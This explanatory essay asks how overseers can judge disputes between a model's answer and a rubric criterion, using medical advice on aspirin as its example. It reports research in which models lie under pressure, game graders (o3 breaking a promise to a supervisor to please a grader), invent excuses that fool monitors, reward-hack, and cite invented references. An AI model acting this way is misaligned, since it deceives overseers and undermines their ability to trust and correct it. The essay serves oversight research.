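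A model lies when its statement under pressure differs from its belief and is meant to mislead, and it is inaccurate when its belief differs from the truth. Among ten prominent models of early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. These models are long out of date, but the method doesn't depend on them.

For the aspirin dispute, the overseer would ask the policy several times, without a rubric, whether a man like this should start aspirin, then ask again with a rubric that rewards recommending aspirin and again with one that penalises it. A sincere policy should advise against aspirin every time, so if the advice changes to match the rubric, the policy is gaming the rubric.

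This comparison can mislead in two ways. First, a physician's rubric is itself some evidence about medicine, so a model that answers sincerely but is uncertain might reasonably shift its answer toward the rubric. For this reason, Ren and colleagues avoided pressure prompts that offer new evidence. Second, a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. In one case, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader's preferences and a user's as a test and wrote the code the user preferred.

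That example comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers avoid both problems by changing what the model believes about its grader through training instead of a prompt. They train two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while the other set swaps these preferences. Both copies then face a coding task that they can complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

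A late training version of o3 with no safety training broke the promise in 87% of runs when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and in 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points during training. The method also identified a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat. That model's behaviour shifted toward the grader's preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

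A developer could do the same with two graders who disagree about aspirin. If both copies still advise the man against it, the wish to please a grader probably doesn't explain the advice. The documents would have to describe the graders' preferences without making any medical claims, or the copies might change their beliefs about aspirin itself. Only an overseer who can train the model can run this test.

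An easier test is to ask the policy, after it answers, whether it did what the task intended. When METR asked o3 this about one of its plans to cheat, o3 said all ten times that the plan did not follow the user's intention. On some other tasks, it consistently said that its cheating was in line with what users wanted. A confession is therefore better evidence than a denial, but some models agree with almost any criticism. The overseer should also ask the policy about answers known to be honest, to see how often it confesses to something it didn't do.

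Confessions also become less reliable if developers reduce the reward whenever a policy admits to a trick, because training will then favour policies that use the trick and deny it. METR similarly argues that penalising a model when a monitoring program detects cheating may teach the model to cheat in ways the program misses.

Good behaviour without a grader is weak evidence by itself that a model won't game one. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on tasks they knew it could cheat on. The model became willing to take seriously harmful actions for a high score, yet it seemed well behaved in evaluations that had no clear grader and offered no reward for misbehaving. To detect gaming, an overseer must therefore compare what a model says in answer to a neutral question with what it does when a reward depends on it.

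### Reading the reasoning and the internals

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes they state a motive in it. In one example picked out by Højmark and colleagues, a user asked o3 for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones. In its reasoning, o3 explicitly set the user's request aside in order to satisfy the grader. A statement like this is strong evidence of gaming.

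Reasoning about the grader is much stronger evidence of gaming than the absence of such reasoning is of sincerity. In tests of two versions of o3, the models reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, they acted to satisfy the grader without mentioning it.

Stated reasons can also be excuses. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, often presenting the hack as legitimate problem solving. In one *ImpossibleBench* task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make Django use a database's new option names instead of the outdated ones, but the changed test required the outdated name to take precedence when both were present. The model wrote code that passed the changed test and justified it as "backward compatibility". The monitor, Claude Opus 4, accepted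 the explanation. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task. Across the SWE-bench tasks, the monitors caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating.

A model's reasoning sometimes contradicts its answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes "answer thrashing" during training, in which the model alternates between two answers. In one transcript, the model is finding the area of a triangle and reaches the equation $-\tfrac{1}{2}S=-12$, which gives $S=24$, but it keeps writing 48. It corrects the mistake and makes it again, writing at one point, "I keep writing 48 by accident." Its final answer derives 24 and then gives the area as 48.

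The correct area is 24, but the reference answer was 48, so training had rewarded the model for the wrong number. Anthropic traced the source of the 48 using an attribution graph, which maps how internal features contribute to an output. The graph led back to a feature for saying "48" that was already active in the problem statement, before the model had calculated anything. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. When applied to a word or symbol in the problem, it returned "the standard answer is 48". Both results suggest that the model had memorised the answer.

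The criterion was wrong, and training had taught the model to satisfy it even though the model could still work out the truth. Anyone looking only at the score would have seen a correct answer and no dispute. This was gaming by definition, since the model earned reward without solving the problem, but the transcript seems more like a failed attempt to be right than a deliberate attempt to earn reward.

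Answer thrashing, in which a model reasons its way to one answer but reports another, could help developers find faulty criteria. Anthropic often saw it on problems with wrong reference answers, so developers could search training records for it. They would find fewer cases in medicine, where a model may recall the advice it was trained to give without deriving anything that contradicts it.

A correctly memorised guideline might produce a similar early signal for "do not start aspirin". Tracing can help distinguish recall from calculation, but the overseer still has to check whether the recalled answer is true.

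Internal evidence can also raise false alarms. To estimate how often Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so, Anthropic applied an activation oracle to 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the model as aware if any of the oracle's 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. The resulting rates were very high. But if the oracle wrongly and independently mentioned an evaluation for just 2% of tokens, this rule would flag about 64% of transcripts in which the model was unaware of the test. Before relying on such a tool in a dispute, an overseer should try it on answers known to come from knowledge or from gaming.

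### Pushing back

The simplest test is to tell the policy that it is wrong and see whether it gives in. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) did this with 14 models and 2,310 scripted challenges, such as "That's completely false", that contained no new evidence. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, and abandoned or replaced it in 17%.

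If a critic says an answer is wrong without giving a reason, a policy whose answer comes from knowledge should keep it, while one that is gaming the grader might change it if it treats the critic as the grader. But a policy that has made a mistake without gaming also has no reason to change its answer.

Firmness also varies between models. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. Suppose a policy keeps its answer 99% of the time when it is right and 97% of the time when it is wrong. An overseer who thought the policy had an even chance of being right should raise that estimate only to 50.5% after seeing it keep its answer. If the figures were 90% and 60%, the estimate would rise to 60%. The overseer therefore needs to know how often the policy keeps a wrong answer. This study did not measure that, because it recorded whether models kept their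 claims but not whether the claims were true.

A model giving in when challenged is weak evidence too. Alnasser and colleagues cite earlier work in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time after being asked "are you sure?", and their accuracy fell by 17% on average, so many of them must have given up correct answers. An apology may not be a retraction either, since 59% of the replies with an explicit apology in the newer study still maintained the original claim.

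A model may also stand by a claim it would deny if asked neutrally. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure in MASK, one of which tests whether a model doubles down on a falsehood it has already produced.

Pushback is more informative when the overseer varies the facts as well as the pressure. The overseer could first say that another doctor disagrees, without giving a reason, and then say that the man has already had a heart attack. Advice based on knowledge should stay the same after the first challenge and change after the second. A policy of discouraging every drug would leave the advice unchanged both times, and a policy of agreeing with every critic would change it both times.

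### Sincere and wrong

A policy could pass all five tests and still be wrong about aspirin. In MASK's terms, the tests compare what the model states ($S$) with what it believes ($B$), but the dispute is about what is true ($T$). Accuracy and honesty can also diverge across models. Among 27 models that Ren and colleagues compared, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60).

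GPT-5.6-Sol took a wrong minus sign from a published physics paper, which shows how a model can make a sincere error. The model would probably have given the same answer if it were not being scored, and its reasoning would have pointed to a real source. It might also have defended the answer against a sceptical physicist.

Training can also produce sincere errors. Højmark and colleagues instilled false beliefs in models just by training them on documents. If training on the aspirin rubric changed a policy's beliefs in the same way, the policy would recommend aspirin with or without the rubric, and none of these tests would show that it had learned the advice from a false criterion.

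Under the earlier invented figures, a criterion that the strong policy with gaming failed had a 28% chance of being wrong. A perfect test of sincerity would raise that chance to 70% by removing the failures caused by gaming. A test that caught 80% of the gaming and wrongly flagged 10% of the sincere answers would raise it to about 53%. If all the weak policy's failures on sound criteria were honest errors, even a perfect test would change nothing for that policy, because all its objections would be sincere even though 91% of them would be mistaken.

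## Does it help that other models give the same answer?

An overseer who has ruled out gaming still needs evidence about the answer itself, because the policy could still be wrong. One easy way to get evidence is to ask several other models the 62-year-old man's question, without showing them the rubric or the policy's answer, and count how many also advise against aspirin. The value of that count depends on how often the models would make the same mistake.

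### Separate and shared errors

Suppose the overseer thinks the policy has an even chance of being right about aspirin, and asks a second model. If the policy is right, the second model gives the same advice 90% of the time. If the policy is wrong and the two models err independently, the second makes the same mistake 5% of the time. Agreement then raises the overseer's estimate to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05), or about 95%.

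Now suppose that half of the policy's errors come from texts that misled both models. The second model then repeats all of those errors and 5% of the others, or 52.5% overall. Agreement raises the estimate only to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.525), which is about 63%.

Adding more models would soon settle the question in the first case but not in the second. If the same texts misled all of them, they would all repeat the same half of the policy's errors. Even if a hundred models agreed, the estimate could not rise above 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 67%.

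### Looking for wrong keys

In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used agreement among AI models to look for errors in the answer key of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve chose the same answer, which differed from the key. Yue and Vance could resolve 63 of these disputes, and the key was wrong in all 63. The models were right in 61. In the remaining two, one question had no fully correct option, and on the other, experts chose an option that differed from both the key and the models' answer.

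One question is how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. According to the answer key, both fall, but all twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models are right, because GDP measures what a country produces, and the purchase raises consumption by exactly as much as it lowers net exports.

Even if the key is right in all six unresolved cases, it was wrong in 91% of the disputes. An earlier expert review, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), estimated that about 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain an error of some kind, so unanimous disagreement with the key was a strong sign that the key was wrong. That review had already found 34 of the 63 wrong keys. The models may have learned some of its corrections, which have been public since 2024, but this cannot explain the other 29 errors, which Yue and Vance found.

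Agreement among models also missed most of the known errors. The earlier review had corrected 85 keys among these questions, but the twelve models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of the original keys. A single dissenting model breaks unanimity, and some models give the same wrong answer as the key. *Are We Done with MMLU?* treats such matches as possible evidence that models memorized the test. An overseer therefore cannot conclude that a criterion is sound just because other models satisfy it.

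Models can all fail a question without agreeing on an answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 models to MMLU-Pro, a successor to MMLU with more options per question. All 37 failed 160 of the roughly 12,000 questions, but at least 36 of them chose the same answer marked wrong on only seven questions. In six of those seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

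The evidence from medicine is weaker. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models from six developers on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. All twelve missed 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight chose the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer keys and judged 65 of the 107 keys to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. It also questioned the key for 60 of 445 questions on which the four best models disagreed. No clinician checked these verdicts, and Claude may make the same mistakes as the tested models.

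Agreement among eight of the twelve models is also easy to reach by chance on some of these questions. PubMedQA, the source of 42 of the 107, has questions about what a study's abstract shows, and the only possible answers are "yes", "no" and "maybe". Once all twelve models have missed the key's answer, only two options remain. If each model chose between them at random, at least eight would agree 39% of the time. With three wrong options, as on the other benchmarks, that figure falls to 6%. On one PubMedQA question, all twelve models answered that a count of ovarian follicles predicts the outcome of fertility treatment better than age and a hormone level do. The key's answer is "maybe". The criterion may be too narrow, or the models may all have overlooked the same qualification.

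Agreement between models finds fewer errors in an answer key that reviewers have already cleaned. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched *PHYSICS*, a collection of exam problems for PhD students, for reference answers that two Qwen models had both contradicted with the same answer. Independent re-derivation led to only five corrections, while a separate audit corrected reference answers in 245 problems. A later review of problems that all five leading models had missed removed 75 of the remaining 1,109 problems. Language-model agents did much of this checking, and two of them were also among the models that the benchmark tests, so agreement between those two models and the final key doesn't independently confirm either.

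In *The Shared Word* (2026), repeated answers that were missing from the key were almost always wrong. The paper tests models on Dutch puzzles that ask for one word that fits three clues. The researchers reviewed 532 missing answers that had come up at least six times across their experiments, and only three deserved credit. Some of the repetition may come from several runs of one model. The puzzles also make shared mistakes more likely, because many models can choose the same word that fits only two of the clues.

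### How often do models make the same mistake?

Researchers can measure shared mistakes by checking how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same option 50% to 71% of the time, depending on the Claude model. They would have matched 27% to 38% of the time by chance, given how often each model chose each letter. Each comparison is based on only 12 to 15 questions, and the lowest of the three results could be due to chance.

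The pattern also appears in law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the majority often outvoted a model that had the right answer. So if the policy is stronger than the models the overseer consults, their disagreement with it is only weak evidence that it is wrong.

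Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, derives how often a whole panel will agree on one wrong answer. Let $M$ be the number of models, $a$ their average accuracy and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. When a model errs, it gives the most tempting wrong answer with probability $s$. Liu assumes that questions vary in difficulty and that the models err independently on questions of equal difficulty. The panel then agrees on a wrong answer with probability

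$$F=s^M\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j},\qquad k=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

The product is the probability that all $M$ models err, and $s^M$ is the probability that they then all give the same wrong answer. If four models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all four err on $0.2^4$, or 0.16%, of questions. With $\rho=0.5$, $k$ is 1 and the product is $0.2\times0.6\times0.733\times0.8$, so all four err on about 7% of questions. If $s$ is 0.9, they all give the same wrong answer on 4.6% of questions.

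A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Liu measured 0.47 between models from different families, 0.52 within one family and 0.68 between repeated answers from one model. The consequences depended heavily on the subject, as the results for a panel of four models from different developers show:

| Benchmark | All four give the same wrong answer | Accuracy when all four agree |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics, 60 problems) | 0% | 100% |
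| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 14.3% | 70.2% |

When models get a competition mathematics problem wrong, they usually give different numbers. On GPQA, models that answered incorrectly sometimes followed the same convention, such as giving a thermochemical quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question needed a different one.

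These figures count every wrong key as a shared mistake by the models. Six of the seven near-unanimous "errors" in the earlier MMLU-Pro test came from the question or its key, so 14.3% is probably too high. But faulty keys do not explain all shared error. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), different models' errors on rough numerical estimates had correlations of 0.37 to 0.60. Removing the 5.5% of reference answers that an audit flagged as possibly wrong changed the average error the models shared on a question by only about 5%.

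Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that when models judge other models' answers, the errors of judges from different developers are about as correlated as those of judges from the same developer. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen judge's errors were more similar to those of a judge from Google's Gemma family than to those of a smaller Qwen judge. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites a study of more than 300 models in which the larger and more accurate ones had the most correlated errors, even across developers. The models best able to check a strong policy may therefore be the most likely to share its mistakes.

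An overseer cannot use agreement alone to measure how often models share mistakes in a field. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tried a standard statistical method that infers error rates from the pattern of agreement, but the method assumes that models err independently once the true answer is fixed. The overseer needs questions from that field with verified answers.

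### Copies of the same policy

Asking the policy the same question many times gives the overseer even less independent evidence, because every copy has the same parameters. If training made the policy discourage every drug, all its copies will discourage aspirin, so their agreement cannot rule out gaming. If the policy learned an outdated guideline, the copies will all repeat that too.

Asking the policy the same question repeatedly shows how consistent its answer is. Ding analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered each GPQA question 50 times. On 77% of the runs, it gave one answer at least 80% of the time, but 48% of these consistent answers were wrong.

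Small changes to the question or the model don't make the answers independent. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presented each question eight times with the options in different orders. Depending on the model, 12% to 27% of the questions got the same wrong answer all eight times. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compared two copies of a very small Qwen model, with parameters stored at different numerical precisions. Disagreement between the copies predicted errors about as well as the first copy's own uncertainty, which takes no extra computation to measure.

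Letting copies of a model discuss a question can make their agreement less reliable. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026), agents running on one Qwen model answered medical questions before and after consulting each other. Unanimity rose from 67.6% to 94.2% of questions, but unanimous wrong answers also rose, from 14.8% to 27.0%. An overseer should therefore collect each model's answer before the models share them.

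New evidence is more useful than more answers. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) took medical questions on which eight answers agreed and asked them again with retrieved evidence against the shared answer. On three benchmarks, wrong answers changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the time and correct ones 3.3% to 5.5%. Suppose a unanimous answer has a 50% chance of being right, and that counter-evidence changes 20% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones. If the answer changes, the chance that the original was right falls to 20%, but if it stays the same, the chance rises only to 54%, because most wrong answers also stay the same.

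### When agreement is informative

Agreement is most convincing when there are many ways to be wrong. Several models that separately derive the same unusual formula are unlikely to have reached it through different mistakes. But if two models both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they must give the same answer. Multiple-choice questions also supply particular wrong answers. When Nananukul and Kejriwal hid the options, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, so some of the agreement on such tests may come from the options themselves. Rubrics usually score free text, which avoids this problem, but advice on whether to start aspirin is still either yes or no.

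Free-form answers can also reveal that a criterion is too narrow. During the development of *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), many models kept giving the same synonyms for an expected answer, and the researchers noticed that these were valid answers missing from the key. The agreement helped because it brought up specific synonyms that someone could check.

It also matters how often the criteria are wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* found errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions its experts checked. When models agree on an answer that contradicts the key there, they are much more likely to have found an error than when they agree on one that contradicts the reference answer in a carefully audited collection.

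The other models should be accurate in the field, answer separately and have had no training on the disputed rubric. A model that never trained on the rubric had no reason to learn a trick that works only on that rubric's judge, so its agreement is some evidence that the policy's answer does not come from gaming. This evidence is weaker when the answer reflects a habit that many developers reward, such as excessive caution.

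For the man asking about aspirin, it also matters which answer the models agree on. Models that all recommend starting it may have learned from the same older medical texts. Those texts would not explain why models advise against it, but those models might all be relying on the Task Force's 2022 recommendation. If so, their agreement comes from a single source, and the overseer would learn more by checking whether the recommendation applies to this patient.

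## What can a check of the literature settle?

To find out whether the Task Force's recommendation covers the 62-year-old man, someone has to read it and compare him with the people it describes. A literature check does the same with everything published on the disputed point, and it tests both the criterion and the policy's answer.

### Turning a dispute into a search

The reviewer begins by rewriting the criterion and the policy's claim as statements that cannot both be true. "Recommends starting daily low-dose aspirin" is an instruction to a grader, so the reviewer restates it as the medical claim that a man of 62 with a ten-year risk of 12%, no cardiovascular disease and no unusual risk of bleeding should start low-dose aspirin. The policy's claim is that he should not. A reviewer who leaves out "no cardiovascular disease" will find plenty of support for aspirin in studies of people who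 have already had a heart attack, and will wrongly uphold the criterion.

The policy's reasons need checking too. "The bleeding risk outweighs the benefit at his age" and "aspirin does nothing to prevent heart attacks" lead to the same advice, but the trials contradict the second claim.

The reviewer then searches for evidence on each statement separately and ranks it by strength. For a treatment, a systematic review of randomised trials normally outranks a single trial, which outranks a study that only observes people who took the drug. A guideline is as strong as the evidence it is based on. The ranking depends on the question, since a side effect too rare to show up in trials may appear only in observational data.

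The next step is to search for later reversals. In 2016, the Task Force left the decision to start low-dose aspirin to the individual. In 2019, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association wrote that it "might be considered" for selected adults aged 40 to 70 with a higher cardiovascular risk and no increased risk of bleeding. In 2022, the Task Force advised against starting it. A reviewer who found only the 2016 and 2019 documents would conclude that doctors could reasonably advise for or against starting it.

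Finally, the reviewer records "contradicted", "supported" or "unsettled" for each statement, with the sources and their dates. The aspirin criterion is contradicted because even the more permissive 2019 guidance only allows a doctor to consider aspirin, while the criterion penalises every answer that does not recommend it. The policy's advice is supported with moderate certainty, the same rating the Task Force gave its own conclusion.

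| Criterion | Policy's claim | What the overseer should do |
|---|---|---|
| contradicted | supported | correct the criterion |
| contradicted | contradicted | correct the criterion, but still mark the answer as wrong |
| supported | contradicted | keep the criterion |
| supported | supported | check whether the two really conflict; the criterion may be too narrow |
| unsettled | unsettled | leave the task out of training until there is better evidence |

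In the last case, dropping the whole task is safer than deleting the criterion. If the criterion were deleted, a policy could gain reward by making sound criteria look doubtful.

### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known check of an answer key against the literature covered part of Humanity's Last Exam, whose physics questions the Yale team re-checked. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for literature research, ran its agent on the exam's biology and chemistry questions and noticed errors in them. In July 2025, after human experts also reviewed answers, it reported that published evidence conflicted with 29 ± 3.7% of the answers to text-only questions in these subjects.

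The margin implies a rough sample size. If 3.7 points were a 95% margin, the sample would need about 580 questions, but the whole exam has only about 450 in biology, medicine and chemistry. If 3.7 points is instead a standard error, it fits a sample of about 150 questions, about 44 of them with contradicted answers, and the 95% range runs from roughly 22% to 36%.

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* attributes the result to a combination of human review and AI analysis, so it does not show how far an overseer could trust the AI agent alone. If 18% of answers are wrong, and an agent flags 80% of the wrong answers and 15% of the correct ones, it will flag about 27% of all answers, but only a little over half of those flagged will be wrong.

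The exam's makers collected questions in a way that made a high error rate likely. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the question writers, contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and it went forward only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. If each attempt was a separate question, 5% of those questions had wrong answers, and models failed nearly all of that 5%, then about a quarter of the 13,000 had wrong answers before human review. Prizes of up to $5,000 also encouraged contributors to find questions that models failed.

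Human reviewers had to remove these errors, but they did not have to verify an answer in full if that would take more than about five minutes. Five minutes may be enough to notice an ambiguous question, but it is rarely enough to check a claim about an obscure insect or an unusual reaction.

The exam's makers responded with their own check, which they added to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Experts disagreed with the official answer on about 18% of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and on 15.4% across the public exam. The figure rose to 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed. Phan and colleagues also announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam they can keep revising.

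The counting rule could therefore explain about 7 points of the 11-point gap between 18% and 29%. The remaining 4 points are about one standard error of FutureHouse's estimate, so chance could explain them. The two checks also measured different things, since FutureHouse looked for published evidence against an answer, while the makers asked whether experts rejected it. Phan and colleagues point out that some answers come from hands-on research, which a literature search can miss. The submission rules allowed questions based on unpublished work and required that a quick search not reveal the answer. A specialist may therefore have been right about something that no paper reports or that published papers get wrong.

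Neither percentage settles an individual question. One question is which foods researchers have recorded adult snakeflies eating, and some of the options are species from New Zealand. The absence of snakeflies there today doesn't rule these options out. According to the *Encyclopedia of Insects*, people introduced snakeflies to New Zealand around the turn of the twentieth century. The insects failed to establish themselves, but someone could have recorded what they ate. If a search finds no such record, it is less likely that one exists, but the agent's index may be missing an old local journal.

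### Repairing the whole exam

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions and put those they could not resolve in a separate category. Outside specialists judged each question, its official answer and the reasoning behind that answer. Several models also attempted each question eight times, which revealed cases where they consistently disagreed with the answer key. Reviewers at Alibaba then accepted a question unchanged only if they found no fault in its wording or answer. In a second stage, two teams of experts independently repaired defective questions, and the Alibaba reviewers chose between the repairs or combined them.

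| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 668 | 27% |
| Repaired and accepted | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Many of the repairs in the middle row changed only the written reasoning, which doesn't affect a model's score, so 46% is not the share of wrong answers. The published scores allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 points on text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and by 10.0 points on the full text-only exam. If the other questions contributed no gain, the changed ones make up about 26% of that exam, and most other models' scores imply the same share. This figure covers every subject and includes notation errors, so it does not confirm FutureHouse's 29%.

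Sometimes the repair itself is open to argument. One question concerns speculative decoding, in which a fast draft model proposes words and a larger target model accepts or rejects them. The target accepts a proposed word $t$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\frac{P_{\text{target}}(t)}{P_{\text{draft}}(t)}\right)$$

The question is what acceptance rate to expect when the same model plays both roles. The original answer was slightly below 1, because graphics chips perform the two calculations differently and rounding produces small differences. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, since the two probabilities are equal in theory. Their answer follows from the formula, but an engineer who had measured the rate on real hardware could defend the original. The question needs to specify whether it is about the algorithm or a running program.

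The share of uncertain questions varied widely by field. In biology and medicine, among the questions not accepted unchanged at the first stage, reviewers judged 58.6% of the answers valid and 38.2% invalid, leaving about 3% uncertain. In engineering, the humanities and physics, about two-thirds to three-quarters were uncertain. For each uncertain question, Zhai and colleagues recorded the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. A different team may still resolve these questions, as the Yale physicists did for many of the physics questions by redoing the calculations.

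The repairs may also be biased toward the models' answers. Disagreement with models drew attention to possible errors, so an official answer that was wrong in the same way as the models' answers would have attracted less suspicion. Models also suggested some of the repairs, although experts made the final decisions.

HLE-Diamond is a newer, smaller version of the exam. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes it as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions, split equally between reasoning and knowledge, and lists the original exam as a legacy test. Answers that were correct when the new set came out can still go out of date, especially for the knowledge questions.

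### When a search misleads

Published evidence can lag behind what researchers already know. Trials take years, and guideline panels then need time to review them. If a policy had advised the man against aspirin in 2017, a reviewer would have called the advice "unsettled", because the Task Force recommendation at the time left the choice open. Five years later, a reviewer would have called the same advice "supported". Neither verdict would show whether the policy had based its advice on the trials or discouraged every drug.

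A policy could also be right about something that nobody has published, for example because it combined findings from two fields that rarely cite each other. The reviewer should then ask for the derivation and check each step. If the policy can only state its confidence, the reviewer should mark the question as unsettled. The same applies to a specialist whose criterion rests on clinical experience.

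When the literature is divided, a reviewer can find respectable support for either side, so whoever chooses the search terms has a lot of influence. A policy asked to defend aspirin could cite the Task Force's 2016 recommendation. That recommendation is real, comes from an authoritative panel and covers the patient's age group, but the panel has since replaced it. To guard against this, the overseer should write the queries before seeing the policy's references, and have someone else search for the opposite conclusion. A policy can also influence its overseers by how it argues, even when all its references are accurate.

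The references may also be wrong or invented. Jake Linardon and colleagues tested this in 2025 by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write six short literature reviews on mental health. Of its 176 references, 35 (about 20%) did not exist. The rate was 6% for major depression but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which are both less studied. Disputed criteria may often concern less-studied topics like these, where a reviewer is also less likely to notice a false reference.

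Web search makes it easier for a model to cite real pages, but those pages may not support its claims. Kevin Wu and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* in 2025 that the sources cited by GPT-4o with web search did not support about 30% of its individual medical statements. Nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Newer systems may do much better, so an overseer should measure the error rate of the system that does the search.

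An average error rate can also be too low for a disputed item. Good sources probably exist if a policy is right, but if it is wrong there may be none, and every reference it gives will then be false, irrelevant or itself mistaken. GPT-5.6-Sol's wrong minus sign came from a physics paper that was correct but about a different quantity. A reviewer therefore has to open each reference, find the relevant passage and check that it concerns the same patient or problem.

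Some tests now build this step into the scoring. In a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, graders check every document against the task's source files. A document that contains a material hallucination, meaning an invented or unsupported statement that matters to the work, gets no credit even if it meets every rubric criterion. A policy therefore can't make up for such a statement by meeting more criteria, though the check is only as reliable as the source files.

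### When the literature is silent

For a mathematical claim, a formal proof can replace a check of the literature. The proof is written in a language that a computer can read, and a small program checks that every step follows from the definitions and axioms. A reviewer does not have to trust the model that found the proof or understand how it did so.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, is one such case. Mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow could "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Until September 2026, a literature check would have shown that the question was unsettled. According to Live Science, OpenAI published a proof that month, produced by its AI agents, that blow-up can occur under a smooth outside force. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites the formally verified result as an example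 of how far models have come. Any criterion that required an answer to rule out such a blow-up would now be wrong, however many specialists had believed it.

The reviewer still has to check that the proof covers the exact statement in dispute. OpenAI's theorem allows an outside force, so it did not settle the case without one. A reviewer who read only "Navier–Stokes solved" could have used the September proof to overrule a criterion it did not contradict.

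One proof doesn't show that a model's other answers are right either. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on simple tasks grouped into sets of four related prompts. The best five answered 96% to 98% of individual prompts correctly, but on average they got all four right in only 85.8% of the sets.

Many disputes need only a calculation. In one chemistry question that Zhai and colleagues repaired, the masses of three copies of a protein and three of a lipid (a fatty molecule) must add up to a known total. This was impossible with the original molecular masses. With the corrected ones, the total is 101,553 daltons and each lipid weighs 1,501 daltons, which fits cardiolipin, a lipid found in cell membranes. But a calculation settles only what follows from its inputs. For the man with severe acidosis, arithmetic can confirm the total of 780 milliequivalents but not how much of it to give in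 the first four hours.

Only an experiment can finally settle most medical questions, and experiments can be expensive. Suppose 1% of people who do not take aspirin have a major gastrointestinal bleed during a trial, and aspirin raises the odds by 58%, as in the Task Force's review. The trial would need about 6,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No developer will run a trial like that to settle a single criterion, so it makes sense to save experiments for criteria that affect many answers or claims that a laboratory can test quickly.

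Later outcomes take less effort to collect but are easy to misread. If the man starts aspirin and does not bleed, the policy could still be right, because most people who take aspirin do not bleed. Outcomes are more useful when the policy has made many comparable predictions. If it gives 200 patients a 10% chance of a bleed and 60 of them bleed, its estimates are far too low. Someone has to record the predictions before the outcomes are known, and the comparison must allow for patients who changed their treatment because of the advice.

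## How should experts decide who is right?

When neither a literature search nor a calculation settles a dispute, someone has to judge it. An overseer without medical training may not know enough to choose between a physician whose criterion recommends aspirin and a policy that advises against it.

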